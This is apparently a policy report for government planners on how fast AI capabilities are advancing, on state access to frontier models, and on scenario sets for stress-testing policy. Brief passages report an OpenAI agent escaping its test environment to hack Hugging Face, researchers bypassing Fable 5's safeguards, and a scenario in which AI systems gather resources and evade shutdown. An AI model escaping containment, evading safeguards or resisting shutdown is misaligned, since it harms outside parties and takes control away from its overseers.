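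The seven-month doubling time is a long-run average. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The three-month figure comes from only two measurements, and the second is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second measurement. Even 5.3 hours would imply a doubling every 3.6 months, so error in that measurement would not bring the doubling time back to seven months.

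A better reason to distrust the three-month rate is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings in the British figures fall in the easier range.

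A doubling time of three months is probably too short to assume for the next three years, though seven months is clearly too long to describe the last two. The rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 40 in November would suggest a doubling every five months, but METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so they may not be comparable. A planner could reasonably test a strategy against doubling times of both 3.6 and seven months.

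The growth rate seems more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, by contrast, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical specialist, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

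### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison with humans also favors AI, because METR's specialists start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, while an experienced caseworker knows the office and its landlords.

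A 50% success rate would be useless for deciding benefits. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would need many more very short tasks. If the curve in the earlier example still held at 99%, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. Even if the doubling time is the same at both levels, as METR expects, the office would have to wait much longer for the reliability it needs.

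Long tasks are also scarce. After a revision in January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) noted that none took more than 30 hours. It also noted that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but METR has to estimate how long people would take on some of them.

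*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units like degrees Celsius, so it is hard to say whether ability is growing exponentially or stalling. This is a sound warning against treating a tenfold longer horizon as tenfold greater intelligence. But a policy usually depends on something narrower that officials can test directly, such as whether an agent can complete a fraudulent claim.

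### Evidence that progress has sped up

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its November newsletter, Epoch put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Small gains need careful interpretation because Epoch's scores for the same model can change. An earlier analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169.

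A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both subjects, and a computer can check the answers, so Epoch warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

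Another sign comes from *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, taken before developers train it for particular jobs. OpenAI published its record of this measure in November 2026. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The figures cover only one company's models predicting that company's own code. They are strong evidence that the underlying technology is improving faster, but much weaker evidence about when a caseworker will notice improvements in the products.

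The most consequential estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the central finding is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders normally don't, but readers have to take much of its assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

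### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

The METR assessment prompted the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

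The forecasters got a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, and mid-2028 by extending the productivity gains that staff report. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report on one company was the largest single influence on them. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer. Filtering the runs may not be enough to fix a model that was so far off in November, and the forecasters call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

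The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though the group's median dates were later. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated programmer was late 2029, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated programmer. AGI and an automated programmer are different milestones, so the dates do not form a single series. Still, a ministry that rewrote its strategy after each update would have done so several times in 20 months.

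In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues examined a range of methods for forecasting AI progress. Surveys collect researchers' estimates, prediction markets and forecasting platforms combine many people's bets or estimates, and compute-based models project the computing power available for training. Each method has gaps. Few forecasts are old enough to score, and independent researchers have not thoroughly tested the influential models.

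| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models | AGI, under varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated researchers are worth more to a company than the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
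| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers gave those answers in 2023, when the best AI systems were chatbots and few people had used an agent. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question about the same milestone can change the median by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift between surveys.

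Different definitions account for much of the 69 years between the survey's own two dates, but for less of the gap between 2047 and 2028. Although the survey's milestone includes physical work and the AI Futures Project's mostly does not, both describe systems that surpass people across a huge range of tasks. Most of the gap between 2047 and 2028 comes from the survey's age and from real disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

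Companies' targets belong in a different category because a company has reasons to sound confident about its own goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is still useful to planners because OpenAI is spending heavily to meet it.

### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that their "in six months" was best read as "in six to 18 months".

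Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had passed that level by July.

Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, after a single new model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, Cotra already thought the forecast looked much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is close to 40 hours.

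These scores are good evidence against treating the cautious forecast as the safe one, but weaker evidence about the next 18 months. The forecasts all covered the same period, so if one unexpected advance made a hundred of them wrong, those failures are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Forecasters may also overcorrect. Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue are the easiest to score, so it remains unclear how well anyone predicted the effects on hospitals or benefits offices. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding suits Todd's broader view, though the article openly scores Todd's own misses.

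### The case for gradual change

A planner can accept every measurement above and still expect gradual change, if the pace depends on how quickly organisations can absorb AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. A better model has to become a useful product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change their procedures, staffing and legal arrangements around it. That last step is limited by how fast institutions change. They cite research finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

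This view does not require AI to stop improving. In September 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* warned that readers who had adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Even if a highly capable agent were available in 2027, a benefits office might need until 2030 to rewrite its appeals procedure and persuade its auditors.

Uneven ability slows progress further, because one task that agents do badly can hold up a whole job. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Two months earlier, the company had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person days. Both reports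 can be true, since an agent may complete some tasks that take a person several days and fail at others that take an afternoon.

METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement. Its staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts. This works best when the score is quick and reliable, but a benefits office may not learn that a refusal was wrong until after a six-month appeal.

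Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between AI performance on tests and in real work. For the best models on 1 September, an extrapolation from METR's chart gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing like models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, which is still a large gap.

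A constant gap would delay change without slowing it. If the time horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, it would reach any given length about five doublings later, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, benchmark time horizons will overstate the pace of progress on real work more each year. But the evidence is a few months of data from one company. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated, not measured, critics suggest that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and there is little comparable data from Anthropic. The conclusion may prove right, but a three-year plan shouldn't depend on it yet.

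Computing power and data could also run short. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces better AI. Extra labour helps less if researchers, human or automated, have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up with no sign of a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, which need more computing power to train.

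Money is a limit as well. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and they can't do that indefinitely. Part of the recent acceleration may also be a one-off. Developers went from using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning to using a lot, and once it takes up most of that power, they can't raise its share much further. Sarma and colleagues consider another "AI winter" plausible and list credit tightening, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes. None of these limits had visibly slowed measured progress by November 2026.

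### Adoption and jobs so far

People have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and 800 million by late 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users in all. These figures count anyone who asks one question a week, so they are weak evidence of how deeply organisations have changed. Revenue is a better sign, and the $100 billion that Todd counts shows that customers find AI worth paying for.

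Jobs have changed much more slowly. Call centres are a good test, because answering routine questions was one of the first things chatbots could do. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a fall of about 2% a year, while the time horizon of the best models grew from minutes to days. In the Philippines, the industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. The global decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it.

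So far, the labour data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit a forecast of sudden transformation, but they can't rule out a sharper change later. A call centre whose AI handles nine calls in ten still needs people to take the tenth and fix the AI's mistakes, and it may cut few jobs until the software is reliable enough to work unattended. Employment could then fall quickly after years of little change in the statistics.

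The benefits office can probably leave the budget's assumption about job losses to an annual review, provided someone watches the employment figures between reviews. The fraud checks need review sooner, because if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double nearly eight times in the 28 months between the first convincing fake claim and the new check, growing from 12 hours to more than 2,600 hours.

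Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. More frequent reviews only help if officials have current evidence to review. METR's chart covers public models but omits some of them, and its results can appear well after a model's release. Anthropic redacted the passages containing the best evidence of how fast it is progressing.

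## The assumption that governments can see and obtain the best systems

Most of what officials know about AI comes from systems that companies sell. A strategy that relies on this knowledge assumes *visibility*, meaning the systems on the market show roughly what AI can do. Many strategies also assume *access*, meaning the state can buy the best systems when it needs them.

A government may be able to see the best systems but not obtain them, or the reverse. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, so British officials had seen the model. Three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew it worldwide to comply with an American order, and British customers lost access. Conversely, a ministry could license the best product on sale without knowing that its maker has a much stronger one it hasn't released.

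### What companies keep back

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An official who had tried only the released products would have had little reason to expect this result.

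Planners have to guess the size of the gap because "far more powerful" is not a measurement. If internal models were six months ahead and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, their horizons would be about three times as long as those of public models. With a one-year lead, they would be ten times as long.

Companies sometimes disclose models they have not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic revealed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the strongest model it offered. A ministry that read the report would have known that the model existed, but not how it would perform on the ministry's own work.

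At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause may well be wise, but it makes the market a worse guide to what the best systems can do. If a company released nothing for six months while its internal models kept improving, a chart of public models would go flat, and officials could mistake that for a slowdown in progress. In Anthropic's case, part of the slowdown might be real, since it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but nobody could tell how much from its products alone.

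### Duties that begin when a product reaches the market

Product law usually starts to apply when a company offers something to customers. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research until September and starts selling it in October. If the developer's duties begin with the sale, the regulator hears about the model nine months after training ended, and may never hear about it if the developer never sells it.

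The EU AI Act is slightly broader. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The incidents of 2026 brought this exemption into dispute. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, describes the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and an OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their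 models' use. It had already judged the documents they volunteered insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and that some argue the research exemption excludes such testing. The wording can support either view. The simulated test that Anthropic meant to run looks exempt, but the one that took place reached real companies. Which model was involved may also matter a lot, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so a company testing a model it already sells in Europe has a weaker claim to it.

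The Commission has not accepted the narrow reading. It was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The exemption assumes that a system can't hurt outsiders while it is still in the laboratory. This capability assumption is reasonable for most software, where the harm begins with use, and the exemption lets a university or start-up do far more experiments than it would if each one needed the paperwork of a finished product. But an agent that breaks into another company during a test makes the assumption false, whatever a court decides about Article 2(8).

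A law could attach duties to development instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could see a model that never goes on sale. However, evaluators in San Francisco would help the American government most, and other countries would depend on what that government or the company chose to share.

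### The American restriction of June 2026

Access failed more visibly. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) called the American order an export ban and noted that it treated Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy like any other foreign country. The article is right about allies, but it implies that the order applied to countries, when it applied to people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

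Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, from both models the order covered. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for selected partners working on cyber defence. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

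| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small number of partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted, but talks continue about other partners, including foreign ones |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Company reports that access is restored |

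The controls lasted 18 days. The order took effect at once and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted it. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in showing this, but if it is right, a foreign buyer could not have predicted the restriction from the model's capabilities.

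The episode was a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and hardly any public body could have built a service around it. If the same thing had happened to a model that a benefits office had spent a year moving its claims onto, the office would have had no notice and perhaps no replacement.

A future order could also be harder on foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have much less reason to push for lifting it.

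Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.6 that summer, releasing it to only a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government. In mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was still choosing which companies could use new models from both developers. Developers can also withhold a model without a government request, as Anthropic did in November.

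### New Zealand's decision to adopt

New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy, *Investing with Confidence*, is to adopt frontier technology from abroad rather than build it. This is a reasonable choice for a country of about five million people, because a national developer would have to compete with companies that spend more on computing than New Zealand's government spends on most public services. But it makes access a capability assumption of the whole plan, which can work only if foreign companies are willing to sell New Zealand their systems.

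Under the negation test, if New Zealand's buyers can't get the best systems and everything else stays the same, the effect depends on the work. An accountancy firm that wants help with tax returns can use last year's model and keep most of the productivity gain. A government security team looking for flaws in hospital software is worse off, because attackers may already have something better. Mythos 5 was built for that kind of work, and the first organisations to get it back in June were American. New Zealand is a close intelligence partner of the United States, but the order made no exception for partners.

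So New Zealand's economic aims probably don't depend on getting the best systems early, at least if they arrive eventually (at least one published scenario has allies waiting for them). Its security aims depend much more on early access. A strategy that treats "AI adoption" as a single goal hides this difference.

### The argument for a European preparedness plan

Europe is large enough to have more choice. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the non-profit Centre for Future Generations, argue that it should decide soon what to do with it. Their argument has four steps:

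1. AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.
2. States that deploy it successfully could gain major economic and military advantages.
3. Europe is not ready. Its governments know too little about frontier AI, its competitive position is weak, and its strategies are scattered across institutions.
4. On its present course, Europe may therefore have to choose between "deep dependence on foreign AI systems" and relative economic and strategic marginalisation.

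The third step has the most evidence behind it. European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, and EU start-ups attract 6% of global venture funding for AI. Europe has some leverage, mainly through ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Negele and colleagues think this leverage would be hard to use, because of geopolitical sensitivities and because partners may worry about the spread of more powerful AI.

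They also find that visibility into AI capabilities is uneven across Europe. Britain has built up expertise in its AI Security Institute, but Germany takes no part in key international forums on AI safety, and the EU's AI Office has a narrow mandate and a fairly small budget. With few leading developers at home, European officials often rely on outsiders to tell them what AI can do. EU leaders are aware of the idea of AGI, but their policies do not yet reflect how soon they expect it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it the following year.

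The report recommends an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and led by someone of his standing. The new report would take months, not years, and its main task would be to work out which capabilities Europe can buy from partners, which it must control itself and where it should invest. Negele and colleagues defend recommending another report on the fair grounds that investing too early and failing to secure access could both be very costly.

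Their research ended in November 2025, before the June restriction, which makes the warning about dependence more convincing. Newer forecasts also make the 2030–2040 window look late, which adds urgency but makes a study followed by years of funding negotiations less useful. In the meantime, ministries could start deciding what to buy and what to control by asking what would happen if a supplier disappeared for 18 days, and then for a year. The answer is very different for software that writes up meetings than for a system that guards the tax database.

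### Replies to the worry about access

Governments that cannot get the best commercial systems can use *open-weight* models, which developers publish for anyone to download. No foreign government can switch off a copy running on a ministry's own machines. Chinese open-weight models also rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the model that handles requests Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks, Axios reported in June. American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

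How much a lag of six to twelve months matters depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every seven months, the trailing model's horizon is about two to three times shorter than the leading model's. If they double every 3.6 months, it is three to ten times shorter. The gap with models that companies keep to themselves may be even larger. The supply of new open models could also stop. In Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. A ministry would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind newer models.

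A stronger reply is that most public services don't need the best systems. During the 18 days in June, an office that used any other Claude model could carry on as before. The standard for sorting payslips, transcribing meetings and drafting letters stays much the same from year to year, and once a model meets it, a better one adds little. The exceptions are jobs in which an opponent sets the standard. The benefits office has to detect claims forged with the best system a fraud ring can get, and that system will keep improving whether or not the office's own does.

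Building a national model would give a government more control, but it would be expensive and could well fail. If the model ended up a year behind the frontier, the government would have paid for roughly what it could have downloaded. Public investment in computing power is more flexible, because a state can use it to run other people's models. The best argument for some domestic development may be that people who have trained a large model themselves, even a mediocre one, are harder to mislead about what a foreign company's model can do.

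## The scenario sets that governments test policy against

Officials who can't see the strongest AI systems, or be sure of buying them, have to plan for more than one future. Several public bodies and research groups have written scenarios for them to use. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, meant for testing plans and not as a prediction. A scenario set is a handful of these, chosen to differ in ways that matter to policy. A ministry can *stress-test* a policy by checking how it performs, and where it fails, in each scenario.

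Testing a policy against a set of scenarios can only reveal problems that arise in those scenarios. If organisations use AI everywhere in every scenario where it is powerful, the test won't show how the policy would work if AI were powerful but few organisations used it.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, in four stages:

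1. Officials picked five *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can yet settle. They covered capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
2. For each one, they described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030.
3. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
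4. Officials turned those five into full narratives.

The checking in the third stage is called morphological analysis, and Norway has used it to plan security policy. Its main advantage is that it handles many uncertainties at once, while the more familiar two-by-two grid handles only two.

The June 2026 edition uses the same method with six uncertainties. Labour displacement now has its own axis, because it is a different question from how widely organisations use AI. Each axis runs from 1 to 5. At 1 on the capability axis, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones. At 5, it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive tasks and learns from its mistakes. A high security score means that systems act as intended and stay under human control.

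| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six axes with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, so these five scenarios are a very small sample. The scores are also rough. For instance, the narrative gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution, but an annex to the same document gives it a 2.

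### What AI does and what people do in each future

In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data are scarce and current designs reach their limits. AI still writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent assistant. Skilled people remain better at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive judgements. Organisations often give AI little autonomy because they worry about liability, reliability and public opposition. Many office workers run several agents at once and check on them periodically.

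In *Open Frontier*, AI systems are equally capable, but conflict in East Asia has restricted the supply of chips, and most businesses rely on cheap open-weight models. They often give these models a lot of access and autonomy. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown. Armed forces keep people in the loop, but choosing a target often takes seconds where it once took hours, which leaves a person too little time for effective oversight.

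In *Augmented Growth*, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. People direct teams of AI agents, review their output, deal with clients and colleagues, and set strategy. Many jobs disappear, but many new ones are created, and unemployment stays stable.

In *Transformation Economy*, equally capable agents carry out entire projects. People are not involved in most cognitive tasks. They still give final approval to high-level strategic decisions, but they overrule the AI less and less often. Only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs.

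People are also out of the loop in *Take-Off*, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and human sign-off is only a formality. A partnership between the US government and leading US companies controls the best systems. The government gets them first, its Five Eyes intelligence allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. New Zealand's plan to adopt foreign technology would still work, but always with a delay.

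### Why people stay in the loop in one future and leave it in another

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios describe AI's abilities in almost the same words. This makes the pair the most useful part of the set, because a planner can hold capability constant and change only what people do with it.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, social expectations, the law and practical difficulties keep people involved, as does a shortage of computing power that forces organisations to choose where to use AI. In Transformation Economy, competition overwhelms most of these restraints. An AI replacement costs far less than a worker, and firms that adopt slowly lose business to start-ups built around AI. This encourages other firms to accept the legal risks.

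In Augmented Growth, the benefits office's caseworkers could keep reviewing agents' decisions, and the number of claims might not change much. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels while income tax revenue falls, so more people claim and there is less money to pay them. Every claimant also has access to expert legal drafting, and the Government Office for Science expects institutions to be overwhelmed because filing is so easy. By the time the 300 automatic appeals arrived, the office would probably have let many of its caseworkers go.

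In Augmented Growth, many people's cognitive skills decline because AI does the work that used to exercise them, and many can't do their jobs when the system fails. A caseworker may have the time and authority to overrule an agent but gradually lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. In the scenario's outlook to 2040, the restraints could also stop applying to more and more occupations as society gets used to AI. A government that wanted this future would weaken one of the restraints if it built data centres as fast as it could.

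### How the British set changed after 2023

The Government Office for Science developed the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It dated the report January 2024 but published it in April 2025, when the evidence was more than a year old.

The clearest change is in the scenario with the slowest AI progress. The old set included "AI Disappoints", in which AI had improved somewhat since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. In its replacement, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code. Officials explained that AI is now unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. Capability scores from the two editions can't be compared, because the lowest score now stands for systems substantially stronger than those of mid-2026. For example, "AI 'Wild West'" scored 3 in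 the old set and its replacement, Open Frontier, scores 1, although Open Frontier probably describes more capable systems.

Two other scenarios got new names and scores. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless most firms used it. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" became Take-Off, and its safety score fell from 4 to 1. The most capable future in the new set is therefore also the most dangerous, whereas one of the most capable in the old set was fairly safe.

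Part of that fall comes from a merger. The old set had a separate scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which developers released highly capable open-source models, and misuse and accidents harmed people. Officials thought it overlapped with "Knife Edge" and folded it into Take-Off. But in Take-Off the main developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, so the original idea has largely disappeared. Only scenarios in which progress has slowed now have a distribution score above 3. This gap is odd because the evidence annex cites an estimate that open models currently match closed ones after about three months.

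Augmented Growth filled the vacant place in the set. The 2024 edition had left out largely benign futures because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to get the benefits and contain the risks. The new edition includes a fairly good future to balance opportunities against risks. This helps with stress tests, because a policy can also fail by being unnecessary. For example, a large emergency fund for displaced office workers would look sensible in Transformation Economy but go mostly unused in Augmented Growth.

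### The OECD's four speeds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes futures that differ only in what AI can do. It scores AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The paper also extends METR's time horizons to mid-2030, using a different assumption about their growth in each scenario.

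| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software task completed half the time, mid-2030 | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review the work |
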